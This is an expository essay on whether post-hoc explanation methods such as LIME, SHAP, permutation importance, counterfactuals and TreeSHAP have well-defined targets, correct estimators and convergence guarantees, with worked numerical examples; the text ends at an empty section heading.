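# Existence, correctness and convergence: what it would take to guarantee a post-hoc explanation

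## Background: explanation methods and the language of estimation

A post-hoc explanation is a summary of a model's behaviour, made after training and without changing the model. The model is a function, f. It takes an input with several features (an applicant's income and debts, the words of an email, the pixels of a photograph) and returns a number, such as a credit score or the probability that the email is spam. In a modern neural network, f can involve millions of adjustable numbers, and listing them would not help a loan officer understand a credit score. A post-hoc explanation is much shorter, usually one number per feature or a one-line rule.

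Such a summary can expose faults that a model's accuracy hides. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of a single prediction showed that the classifier had relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labelled "atheism".

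Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, argues that popular post-hoc explanation methods usually lack guarantees that statisticians routinely ask for: that the explanation exists as a well-defined quantity, that the algorithm estimates that quantity, and that the estimate improves with more data. To judge this argument, and whether to rely on these explanations, readers need to know what the methods compute and some terms from estimation.

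### Local and global explanations

A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the whole model, and the two can differ. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to tell one species of iris, versicolor, from two others by petal and sepal measurements. In the local explanations, setosa flowers differed from versicolor because their petals were smaller, and virginica flowers because their petals were larger. Averaging the signed effect of petal size over all the flowers would cancel these opposite effects, and someone who did so might conclude that petal size hardly mattered.

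### What the methods compute

One invented example illustrates all the methods below. A lender scores applicants by the formula f = 2 × income − debt, with both amounts in units of £10,000, and approves anyone who scores 8 or more. The average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £20,000, and so scores 6. One applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, and so scores 5, and the lender refuses the application. The model is simple enough to understand without an explanation, so the reader can check each method's answer by hand.

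The **input gradient**, written ∇f(x), is the list of slopes of f at the input x. Each entry is the rate at which the output would change if one feature increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. For the applicant it is (2, −1). Baehrens and colleagues read the sign of an entry as the direction of a feature's influence and its size as the strength. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies using the gradient for image classifiers by analogy with a linear model, where the weights show which pixels matter. Although a deep network is highly nonlinear, a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the slopes are that function's weights. Pixels with large slopes are those that need to change least to affect the score most.

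**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a linear function over a neighbourhood of the input instead of taking the slope at a point. The program makes altered copies of the input, known as perturbation samples, by switching some features off: it deletes words from a text, say, or greys out patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy and looks for the linear function g that minimises

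Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z runs over the copies, and z′ is the list of on/off switches that produced z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ sets how quickly. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps it readable. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

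For the loan applicant, suppose that switching a feature off means setting it to its average. LIME then returns −2 for income and +1 for debt, meaning that the below-average income lowers the applicant's score by two points and the below-average debt raises it by one. The usual procedure for tables of numbers is less direct. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the program divides each feature's range into bins, four by default, and counts a feature as on when the copy's value falls into the same bin as the original's.

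**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the average output of the model when the features in the set S keep the applicant's values and the program redraws all the others from a stock of background data. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

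φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The formula looks worse than it is. Put the features in some order, reveal the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far the average output moves when feature j has its turn. Then average that movement over all possible orders. The factorials only count orders. If income comes first, the average output moves from 6 to 4. If debt comes first, it moves from 6 to 7, and then from 7 to 5 when income follows. So income gets −2 either way, debt gets +1, and together they make up the difference between the average score of 6 and the applicant's 5. When features interact, the movement can depend on the order, and that is why the formula averages.

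The program can remove income by redrawing it in two ways. Drawing replacement incomes from all applicants, whatever they owe, gives the marginal Shapley value. Drawing them only from applicants who owe what this one owes gives the conditional Shapley value. The two values agree if income and debt are independent, but can differ a good deal otherwise. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but they also propose treating the features as independent to make the averages easier to compute, which gives marginal values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work with the marginal version and describe it as widely used.

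**Permutation importance** is global. It goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001, and the idea is to scramble one feature across the dataset, so that every applicant gets some stranger's income, and to measure how much worse the predictions become. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it as a ratio:

(expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss with the feature intact)

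The loss is any measure of prediction error, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy does not depend on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. Suppose the lender's score forecasts some later outcome with an average squared error of 4, the errors are unrelated to income and debt, and both features have a standard deviation of £10,000. Scrambling income then adds 8 to the squared error and scrambling debt adds 2, so the ratios are 3 and 1.5. Fisher and colleagues point out that retraining the model without income compares two models and does not measure how far either of them relies on income.

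An **anchor** is an if-then rule that almost guarantees the prediction. The standard example, from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), is a model that rates the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor is that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model will predict "positive". A rule's precision is the share of perturbation samples satisfying it that get the same prediction as the original input. Precision must reach a threshold, which Ribeiro et al. set at 0.95. A rule's coverage is the share of all perturbation samples that satisfy it. The best anchor is the rule with the widest coverage among those that meet the threshold. For the loan applicant, "income below £40,000" is an anchor with precision 1, because twice the income is then less than 8 and debt can only lower the score. "Income below £35,000" is just as precise but covers fewer people.

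A **counterfactual explanation** gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduce it with a person who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and would have got it on £45,000. The lender's formula gives the same answer for the applicant here, because 2 × 4.5 − 1 = 8. In general, the explanation is the point x′ closest to x at which the model gives the desired output, so it depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues show this with a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They computed what would lower one student's slightly above-average prediction to the average. The student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. Under ordinary squared distance,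 the grade average had to fall to 1.5, while the exam score barely changed. When they instead summed the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of its feature, the grade average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34.

### Target, estimator, estimate

Several of these definitions include an average over a whole population of inputs, which nobody has in full. This problem is common in statistics, where the usual example is average height.

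The average height of the adults in a country is a fixed number, even if no one knows it exactly. Statisticians call this target quantity the estimand. To approximate it, a researcher measures n people picked at random and takes their average height. This procedure is an estimator, and the number it produces, such as 171.3 cm, is an estimate. A new sample will give a slightly different estimate, although the estimator and the estimand stay the same.

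The bias of an estimator is the gap between the target and the average of its estimates over many repeated samples. If the target is the average height of a population, the average height of a random sample has no bias. Sampling people at a basketball club instead gives a large bias, which comes from the sampling method rather than chance.

According to the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from one distribution converges to the mean of that distribution as the number of draws grows, provided the mean exists. The law does not guarantee that this is the mean we want to estimate. If we try to estimate the average height of a population by sampling only at basketball clubs, a larger sample gives us a better estimate of the mean height of people at basketball clubs.

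The central limit theorem describes the error that remains at a given sample size. If the draws have a finite standard deviation σ, then for large n the sample average scatters around the mean in roughly a bell curve, with standard deviation σ/√n. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the average height of 100 people will typically be off by about 1 cm, and about 95% of such averages will fall within 2 cm of the mean. With 10,000 people, the typical error falls to a millimetre. Halving the error takes four times as many people. The theorem lets a researcher attach a margin of error to an estimate without knowing the target, and Ghidini proposes applying it to explanations, along with the sample average and the law of large numbers.

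The same vocabulary applies to permutation importance. Suppose the target is the expected loss with income scrambled, which is 12 in the lender's case. With n applicants on file, an obvious estimator pairs every applicant with every income in the file and averages the n² losses. But n of those pairings give applicants their own income back, so income isn't scrambled and the expected loss is only 4. With ten applicants, these self-pairings are a tenth of the total, so the estimator's expected value is 11.2, a bias of −0.8. Fisher and colleagues leave out the self-pairings for this reason. More data would also reduce the bias, to −0.008 with 1,000 applicants, whereas it would not have helped at the basketball club.

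### Explanations as functionals

A functional is a rule that takes a whole function and returns a number or a short list of numbers. The highest point of a curve is a functional of the curve, and so is the area under it. The mean height of a population is similar, since it takes an entire distribution of heights and returns one number. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that post-hoc explanations are the same kind of object. They define an explanation as a rule F(f, 𝒟, x) that takes a model f, a data distribution 𝒟 and an input x, and returns a vector.

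Not every method needs all three. The input gradient depends only on f and x. SHAP also uses the distribution, to fill in the features it removes. Permutation importance does not use x, but its distribution must include the true outcomes because the method computes a loss. Some methods for neural networks draw on the inner layers, and two networks with different inner layers can compute the same function. For these methods, Bordt and colleagues note, the functional has to take the network's parameters in place of f. They also note that a functional can fit the definition without being useful, so its inventor still has to establish that it is useful to someone.

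The definition separates the value F(f, 𝒟, x) from the number the software reports. A model with 30 features has more than a billion feature subsets, so a general-purpose SHAP program samples some of them, and it averages over whatever background data it has. LIME draws its perturbation samples at random, so its coefficients are random too, as Garreau and von Luxburg observe, and a second run on the same applicant will usually return slightly different ones. Both programs therefore report estimates, and the target of each estimate is the value of some functional, provided someone has specified that functional.

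## The three criteria and the argument for them

Ghidini has methods like LIME, Grad-CAM and RISE in mind. Grad-CAM and RISE explain an image classifier's output with a heat map of the regions that raised the score for a class such as "dog". Grad-CAM computes the map from gradients inside the network, and RISE computes it from the model's scores for randomly masked copies of the image. She grants that the results are easy to read and the procedures sensible, and thinks this is why people adopted them. But she thinks they lack a theoretical analysis, which would have to establish existence, correctness and convergence.

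Suppose that the data are random draws from some distribution. Existence then means that, for a given model, distribution and input, the definition gives one finite number or vector. Correctness means that the algorithm estimates this quantity rather than another. Convergence means that the estimate approaches a fixed value as the number of samples grows. Ghidini writes that estimates should improve with more data, which already assumes that they are approaching the right value. An estimate can converge without being correct, as in the height survey at the basketball club, which converges to the wrong height. Statisticians call an estimator with both properties consistent.

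She adds that anyone can verify these properties "if and only if" the explanation has a proper mathematical definition. The "only if" is hard to dispute. She quotes a survey by Guidotti and colleagues that defines an explanation as an accurate and comprehensible "interface" between humans and a decision maker. Nobody can prove that an algorithm converges to an interface before someone decides what kind of mathematical object an interface is. The "if" is too strong, though. The largest output a black-box model can produce is precisely defined, but no finite number of test inputs reveals how far the largest output found so far is from it.

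### A formula with blanks

For a definition, Ghidini turns to variable importance measures, the family to which permutation importance belongs. For feature j she writes

I(Xⱼ) = E[ d( s(Xⱼ), s(X̃ⱼ) ) ]

Here X̃ⱼ is a perturbed version of the feature, s is a summary of the model's output, d measures the difference between two summaries, and E is an average over random inputs. A feature's importance is the average change in the output when that feature is perturbed. She does not present the idea as new, and she offers the formula as one possibility among many, since variances, quantiles or whole probability distributions could also be used.

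Almost every symbol in the formula can be defined in more than one way. The summary can be the model's raw output or its loss, and the difference can be squared, absolute or a plain subtraction. The perturbation can add random noise to a feature or shuffle its values, and the average can be over the values of feature j itself or over all the other features. Choosing the loss, subtraction and shuffling gives a version of permutation importance, which is 12 − 4 = 8 for the lender's income feature. The ratio that Fisher and colleagues prefer does not quite fit the formula, because it divides one average by another.

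Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, had found similar blanks in 26 existing methods, including LIME, SHAP, RISE and permutation tests. Three choices determine each method: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises each feature's influence. By combining these choices in new ways, Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new methods. It is therefore easy to produce a target, but harder to say why one wants that target rather than a similar one.

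### One example, worked through

As an example, we use the model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂, where the two features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The summary is the output itself, and we measure the difference between two summaries by squaring it. To perturb a feature, we replace it with an independent copy (a fresh draw from the same distribution). We then average the squared difference over everything random, including the copy.

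A short calculation shows existence. Replacing x₁ with a copy x₁′ changes the output by 2(x₁ − x₁′). The difference between two independent standard normal draws has mean 0 and variance 2, so the expected squared change is 4 × 2 = 8. For x₂ it is 2. Both targets are finite because the normal distribution has a finite variance. If x₁ came from a distribution with infinite variance, its importance would be infinite. Scrambling income and debt in the earlier example added the same amounts, 8 and 2, to the lender's squared error because the lender's formula has the same weights apart from a sign.

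The obvious estimator draws n inputs and n copies and averages the n squared changes. Each squared change has an expected value of 8, so their average does too for any n, and the estimator is unbiased for the stated target. Now suppose that a programmer, as a shortcut, replaces x₁ with its mean, 0, instead of a fresh draw. The squared change becomes 4x₁², which has an expected value of 4. The program still runs without errors, and its estimates converge to half the target as n grows.

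The law of large numbers gives convergence, and the central limit theorem gives its speed. The change 2(x₁ − x₁′) is normal with variance 8, so its square has a standard deviation of 8√2, or about 11.3. The standard error of the average is 11.3/√n, which is 1.13 at n = 100 and 0.11 at n = 10,000. For x₂ it is only 0.28 at n = 100. A hundred draws are plenty to rank the two features, but estimating the importance of x₁ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 50,000. An estimator that used only the first draw would still be unbiased, but its standard error would not shrink as n grows.

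Because the true values are known in advance, we can catch a faulty program. Ghidini calls an explanation wrong if and only if it fails to converge or is not "close enough" to the true value. How close is enough depends on the number of draws, n. An estimate of 9.5 for x₁ from 100 draws is 1.3 standard errors too high, which is ordinary sampling error. The same estimate from 10,000 draws is 13 standard errors too high, and the programmer should look for a bug.

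The targets change if the blanks are filled in differently. With absolute instead of squared differences they are about 2.26 and 1.13, so x₁ is twice as important as x₂ instead of four times. With plain subtraction both are 0, because increases and decreases cancel. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.04 and 0.01. Averaging only over the other features gives 4(x₁ − x₁′)² for x₁, which still depends on the particular values and so is closer to a local explanation. Each version has a target that exists and an estimator that converges to it, including the useless version in which every feature scores 0.

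### The argument, premise by premise

Ghidini does not number her premises, but her case against the popular methods seems to run as follows.

1. An explanation can be right or wrong only relative to some quantity.
2. A guarantee that it is right needs a proof linking the algorithm to that quantity.
3. The popular methods appeared without the quantity and without the proof.
4. So they came with no guarantee that their explanations are right.

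An explanation needs something to be right about, but people often judge explanations without establishing what that is. In Ghidini's example, they call a heat map for a cat-and-dog classifier correct if it highlights the animal. If the model relies on something else, a map that highlights the carpet could be the accurate one. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a test that compares heat maps with the outline of the car will penalise a map that correctly highlights the road.

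Some outputs, however, are wrong whatever the target. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss the common axiom that a feature's importance must be zero if the model's function does not depend on it. A method that gave a positive score to a third feature when explaining 2x₁ + x₂ would violate this axiom, whatever its target. The premise is therefore too strong as a claim about wrong outputs, but it holds up better as a claim about right ones, since the scores (8, 2), (4, 1) and (2.26, 1.13) all satisfy the axiom. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks but deny that they amount to a notion of correctness.

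A longer list of axioms can sometimes single out one answer. Lundberg and Lee prove this for explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up. They show that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores and a baseline sum to the prediction, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the theorem takes the way of removing features as given, so it doesn't determine whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values.

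Helpfulness is worth measuring, but it is a different property from correctness, because someone who feels helped by an explanation may still have been misled. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters found them moderately or significantly helpful, although 44% reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they misunderstood.

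The natural alternative to a proof is testing, and Ghidini herself recommends using simulated data for which the true explanation is known. Haufe and colleagues also favor such benchmarks but regard them as partial validation, because no collection of test cases covers every realistic setting. Testing therefore can't replace a proof, since a guarantee must also hold in untested cases.

Proofs are often possible even for a network with millions of parameters. In the worked example, convergence required only independent draws and a finite mean, so the same proof would work for a network of any size, though 8 and 2 would be replaced by numbers that nobody can calculate by hand. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue more generally that a guarantee need not cover the whole learning process or require a theory of deep learning. For instance, one can prove that a counterfactual explanation changes only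 a few features, even when the model is complex.

A better objection comes from the history of deep learning, where the algorithms came first and the theory is still incomplete. Perhaps explanation methods can mature in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since its predictions kept improving, and that explanation research has none. This seems right, but it also slightly weakens the demand for proof, because a field with a good enough measurement can make a lot of progress without theorems. The demand for a target still holds, because nobody can measure the error of an explanation without one.

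The historical claim that popular methods were introduced without a defined quantity or a proof needs qualifying. It fits Grad-CAM best. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each of the network's feature maps (grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs). It uses these averages as weights, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The paper describes each weight as capturing the "importance" of its map but does not define importance separately. Its evidence is empirical. The heat maps locate objects well, and in user studies they helped people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

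LIME is a mixed case. Ribeiro and colleagues describe its perturbation samples as a way to approximate the error they want to minimise, which suggests a target. But the only formula they give for that error is a sum over the samples drawn, so the minimiser changes from run to run. Their only remark on convergence is that the method is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of its weights. Garreau and von Luxburg published the first theoretical analysis four years later and proved convergence for linear models. So the premise was true of LIME in 2016 but only partly true by the time Ghidini wrote.

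The premise partly fails for RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the model's expected score over random masks, given that the mask leaves the pixel visible. This is a target in Ghidini's sense, and they state it before introducing the algorithm, which estimates it by averaging over sampled masks. They do not prove convergence, but for masks that either show or hide each pixel, it follows from the law of large numbers because the score is a probability and so lies between 0 and 1.

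SHAP, which Ghidini does not name in this complaint, came with a target and a uniqueness theorem, but no general proof that the algorithm reaches the target. Lundberg and Lee propose an optional shortcut that assumes the features are independent. If the features are dependent, this shortcut may make the program converge to something other than their conditional target. They also offer a second optional shortcut, which treats the model as linear.

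The premise describes the field as a whole better than it describes these famous methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed new methods but only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanation should achieve. A language model read the papers, and it agreed with a human check on 88% of 25 sampled answers. An error rate of 12% is large relative to a finding of 11%, but even if the same rate applied here and every error was a missed definition, the share of papers with a formal definition would still be below a quarter. The sample also includes many papers on the inner workings of networks, so these figures don't describe methods like LIME alone.

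Some closely related proposals preceded Ghidini's, although she writes that, to her knowledge, nobody had yet outlined even a tentative solution to the field's foundational problems. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) recommend starting with a question about the world and checking whether it could be answered from the data, before estimating the answer and its uncertainty. They build on work from 2021 that provided a ground truth and confidence intervals for permutation importance and for partial dependence plots, which are curves of a model's average output as one feature varies.

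### Targets that come for free

Bordt and colleagues appear to contradict Ghidini outright. They define a statistic of a function as the rule F(f, 𝒟, x) from the previous section, and they hold that this definition captures "most, if not all" local post-hoc explanation algorithms. Their examples include SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and the nearest input with a different label. If Grad-CAM is already a well-defined functional, it is hard to see what Ghidini thinks is missing.

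Bordt and colleagues resolve most of this in a short remark at the end of their list, where they explain that by an algorithm they mean the function it implements. Any deterministic program that takes a model and an input and returns a vector implements some function, so in this sense it always has a target, which is whatever it returns. Every such program therefore satisfies existence, but it also satisfies correctness, even if it has a bug. Suppose that a bug doubles the second score in the worked example, so that the program's estimates converge to 8 and 4. The 4 is the right answer for x₂ if the program defines its own target, but it is too high by 2 if the target is the expected squared change, which anyone can work out on paper before writing any code.

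Ghidini asks for a target of the second sort, one that someone could state without mentioning the algorithm. Haufe and colleagues call the alternative circular, since "the method defines the problem it solves". Their example is LIME, whose inventors never specify which features it would be correct to highlight. Ghidini's position is compatible with that of Bordt and colleagues, because they describe the mathematical form that explanations have, while Ghidini describes what a proof of correctness would need.

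When an explanation algorithm is random, its output does not by itself define a target. LIME's coefficients vary between runs, so it does not implement a single function of f, 𝒟 and x. The target could be the average output over many runs with 5,000 perturbation samples each, or the limit as the number of samples goes to infinity. These can be different vectors, so someone has to choose which one is the target.

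For Grad-CAM, which draws no samples, the free target is its formula, and the program computes that exactly. But users want to know which regions were important to the prediction, and the formula's output shows this only if the formula measures importance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this gap a mismatch between estimand and claim. In one of its examples, a researcher shows that a simple linear rule can read a concept off a network's activations, and reports this as evidence that the network computes the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) traces a similar problem to questions like "What does this head do?" (a head is one component of a language model). Such a question has no definite answer until the researcher specifies what quantity would count as one.

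## Existence: when a definition picks out one quantity

A formula for an explanation may not define a single quantity. It may have no finite value, several equally good values, or different values for two programs that compute the same function. Ghidini asks whether explanations exist in general as well-defined quantities, but gives no example of one that does not. Such examples are easy to find. Some are technicalities that a small change to the definition removes, but others concern SHAP as people compute it in practice, and researchers still disagree about those.

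### Averages that have no value

Most of the targets in the previous sections are expected values, and some random quantities have no expected value. The textbook case is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that the average distance from the centre is infinite. Suppose a model returns its only feature, f(x) = x, and that feature follows a Cauchy distribution. If importance means the expected absolute change in the output when an independent copy replaces the feature, it is infinite. The expected signed change is undefined, despite the symmetry, because the increases and the decreases both average to infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no value. SHAP values are also undefined, because they divide up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which doesn't exist here. A program would still print a number, but the average of n Cauchy draws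 has the same distribution as a single draw, so the number is as erratic after a million draws as after one.

*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) excludes such cases by assuming that the absolute value of the model's output has a finite average. A model that returns a probability always meets this condition because its output lies between 0 and 1, but a model that predicts insurance losses might not. The condition is slightly too weak for marginal Shapley values. Suppose that two Cauchy features are always equal and that f = x₁ − x₂. The model predicts 0 for every real case, so it meets the condition. But the marginal value of x₁ requires averaging x₁ − x₂ over fresh draws of x₂ with x₁ held fixed, and that average does not exist. The paper's theorems on marginal values use a stronger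 condition that covers these recombined inputs.

Conditional Shapley values require averages such as the expected score among applicants who earn exactly £30,000. If income varies continuously, the probability of earning exactly this amount is zero, so the elementary formula for a conditional average would divide by zero. Probability theory therefore defines the average for all incomes together, as a function of income, and treats two such functions as the same if they differ only on incomes with a total probability of zero. The value at £30,000 could be set to a million without changing the average over any group of applicants that has positive probability.

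The usual remedy is to choose the version of the function that varies smoothly with income. This often works, but the answer can still depend on how we record each case. Take two independent standard normal features and the model f = x₁², and ask for the average output when the two features are equal. If we record the difference x₁ − x₂ and condition on it being 0, the average is 1/2. If we record the ratio x₁/x₂ and condition on it being 1, the average is 1, even though both conditions pick out the same cases. The answers differ because a narrow band of differences around 0 has the same width everywhere, whereas a narrow band of ratios around 1 widens away from the origin and so includes more of the large values.

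Miroshnikov and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining a randomly drawn applicant instead of a named one. Their explanation is a random vector, and two versions of it can differ only for a set of applicants with probability zero. This is enough for the theorems below, but the guarantee covers almost every applicant without ensuring that any particular applicant is covered. It does not cover an applicant whose combination of features never occurs in the data.

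### No nearest point, or too many

A counterfactual explanation is the closest input that gets a different decision, but sometimes no input is the closest. Suppose a model accepts x whenever x is greater than 0, and we want to explain why it refused −1. It would have accepted 0.1, but 0.01 is closer, and 0.001 is closer still. Because the model refuses 0, every accepted point has another accepted point between it and −1. The lender from the earlier sections approves scores of 8 or more, so its refused applicants have a nearest approved point, but they would not have one if it approved only scores above 8.

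Günther and colleagues propose a repair for this problem in an appendix. They let the step v from the input leave the decision unchanged, as long as every slightly longer step, (1 + ε)v with ε > 0, changes it. For the input −1 this gives the point 0, which has the same label as −1. They consider this harmless because the user still learns that no closer point has a different label. Taken literally, though, the condition covers large ε as well as small. If the model accepted only the points between 0 and 1, a long enough step would go past 1, so no v would qualify. It is simpler to take the nearest point that is either in the accepted set or on its edge. That point exists as long as the model accepts something.

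Ties are harder to rule out by definition. A lender might score applicants by income minus debt, and an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 might fall £10,000 short. If distance is the total number of pounds changed, earning £10,000 more is exactly as near as repaying the whole debt, and so is any mixture of the two that adds up to £10,000, so the applicant has infinitely many nearest counterfactuals. Under squared distance there is only one, which is to earn £5,000 more and repay £5,000, but the lender would need a reason to prefer that measure besides the fact that it breaks the tie.

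According to *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022), people commonly either ignore this problem or choose a formal definition that forces a single answer. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) takes the counterfactual to be whichever solution the program returns. This again guarantees that a target exists, but it also means the program's choice can never be wrong. The paper attributes non-uniqueness to local optima, which are points better than all their neighbours but not necessarily the best overall. That seems to me to be a separate problem, because a program stuck in a local optimum may have missed the one right answer, whereas in a tie no single answer is right.

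*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proposes a more principled option, which is to report all the nearest points together. The set of nearest points is one object even when it has many members. The proposal follows the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who analysed sentences of the form "if A were true, B would be true". On the closest-world reading, such a sentence holds if B is true in all the worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. Both of the problems above had already come up in philosophy. Stalnaker assumed a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties and denied that there must be a closest world. If a printed line is slightly shorter than an inch, there is no closest world in which it is longer than an inch, for the same reason that −1 has no nearest positive number.

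*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* measures closeness by the number of features that differ. This number is always whole, so a minimum exists whenever some input gets the other decision. But the size of a change no longer matters, so for the applicant who is £10,000 short, incomes of £40,000 and £4 million would be equally near.

Even where the nearest counterfactual is unique, a small change in the input can make it jump. Suppose a model accepts x if x is at least 1 or at most −1. The nearest accepted point to 0.001 is 1, and the nearest to −0.001 is −1, so two almost identical applicants get opposite advice. Artelt and colleagues regard such jumps as a form of unfairness. They prove that if two inputs are at most ε apart, and the first is at distance D from its counterfactual, then the two counterfactuals are at most 2ε + 2D apart. They call this bound rather loose, but it can't be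 improved much without further assumptions about the model, since in the example above it gives 2.002 and the true distance is 2.

### One function, two trees

Some explanations depend on how a program computes a function as well as on which function it computes. The best-known case is TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes Shapley values quickly for decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below some threshold, and returns a number at the end of each path. The interventional version of TreeSHAP estimates marginal Shapley values from a background dataset. The original, path-dependent version is meant to estimate conditional values and needs no background data. To find the average output when it keeps only the features in a set S, it follows the applicant's branch at each test of a feature in S, and at every other test it follows both branches, weighted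 by the share of training data that went each way.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function but get different explanations. The function takes two features, x₁ and x₂, each either positive or negative. It returns 2.03 if x₂ is negative. If x₂ is positive, it returns 1 when x₁ is negative and 2 when x₁ is positive. In 33% of the data both features are negative, in 39% both are positive, in 27% only x₂ is positive and in 1% only x₁ is. Tree A splits on x₂ first, and then on x₁ only if x₂ is positive. Tree B splits on x₁ first, and then on x₂ in both branches.

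Suppose x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is about 1.74, so the scores must add up to −0.74. If the algorithm keeps only x₁, it follows both branches of tree A's first split, which is on x₂, with weights of 34% and 66%, and gets 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.35. In tree B it first follows the branch for negative x₁, where the data divide 33 to 27, and gets (0.33 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1) / 0.6 = 1.57. If it keeps only x₂, it gets 1.59 for tree A and 1.40 for tree B. The Shapley formula turns these averages into the scores below. For the conditional values, I assumed that the data spread evenly within each of the four combinations of signs.

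| Explanation of the same prediction | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree A | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP, tree B | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal Shapley values, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional Shapley values, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 |

The feature that lowered the prediction most is x₁ for tree A and x₂ for tree B, because the order of the splits determines which feature gets a conditional average and which gets a marginal one. Tree A splits on x₂ first, so keeping x₂ restricts the data before the split on x₁ and gives the correct conditional average. Keeping x₁ gives the marginal average, because the split on x₂ uses weights from the whole dataset. Tree B splits on x₁ first, so keeping x₁ gives the conditional average and keeping x₂ gives the marginal one. If the features were independent, the two kinds of average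 would be equal and the trees would not disagree.

Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees are almost equally good by the measures that training algorithms use to select splits. Training could therefore plausibly produce either tree, and the order of the features reverses between them for at least the 27% of inputs with these signs. United States law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the main factors behind the decision, so a lender could give a different main factor for the same decision from the same function, depending on which tree training produced.

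Miroshnikov and colleagues conclude that path-dependent TreeSHAP does not give each model a single explanation. It does give each tree a single explanation, so one could secure existence by defining the explanation as an explanation of the tree. An engineer who wants to simplify the tree might accept this definition, but an applicant has less reason to, since the order of the tree's questions made no difference to the decision. The developers also seem to have moved away from the path-dependent version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default.

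Layer-wise relevance propagation can give different scores for two neural networks that compute the same function. The method starts from a network's output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every input has a share. In one common version, each unit divides its share among the units that feed it in proportion to their positive contributions. For the function f = x₁ at the input (1, 1), a network that copies x₁ to the output gives the scores (1, 0). Another network computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, then returns h₁ − h₂, which is again x₁. Only h₁ contributes positively to the output, so it receives the whole score of 1 and divides it equally between its two inputs, giving (1/2, 1/2).

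A method can use a model's internal structure without having this defect. For CatBoost, a library that builds trees with the same split at every node on a given level, Filom and colleagues derive a formula that computes marginal Shapley values from the trees' parameters. Those values still depend only on the function and the data distribution.

### When two models count as the same

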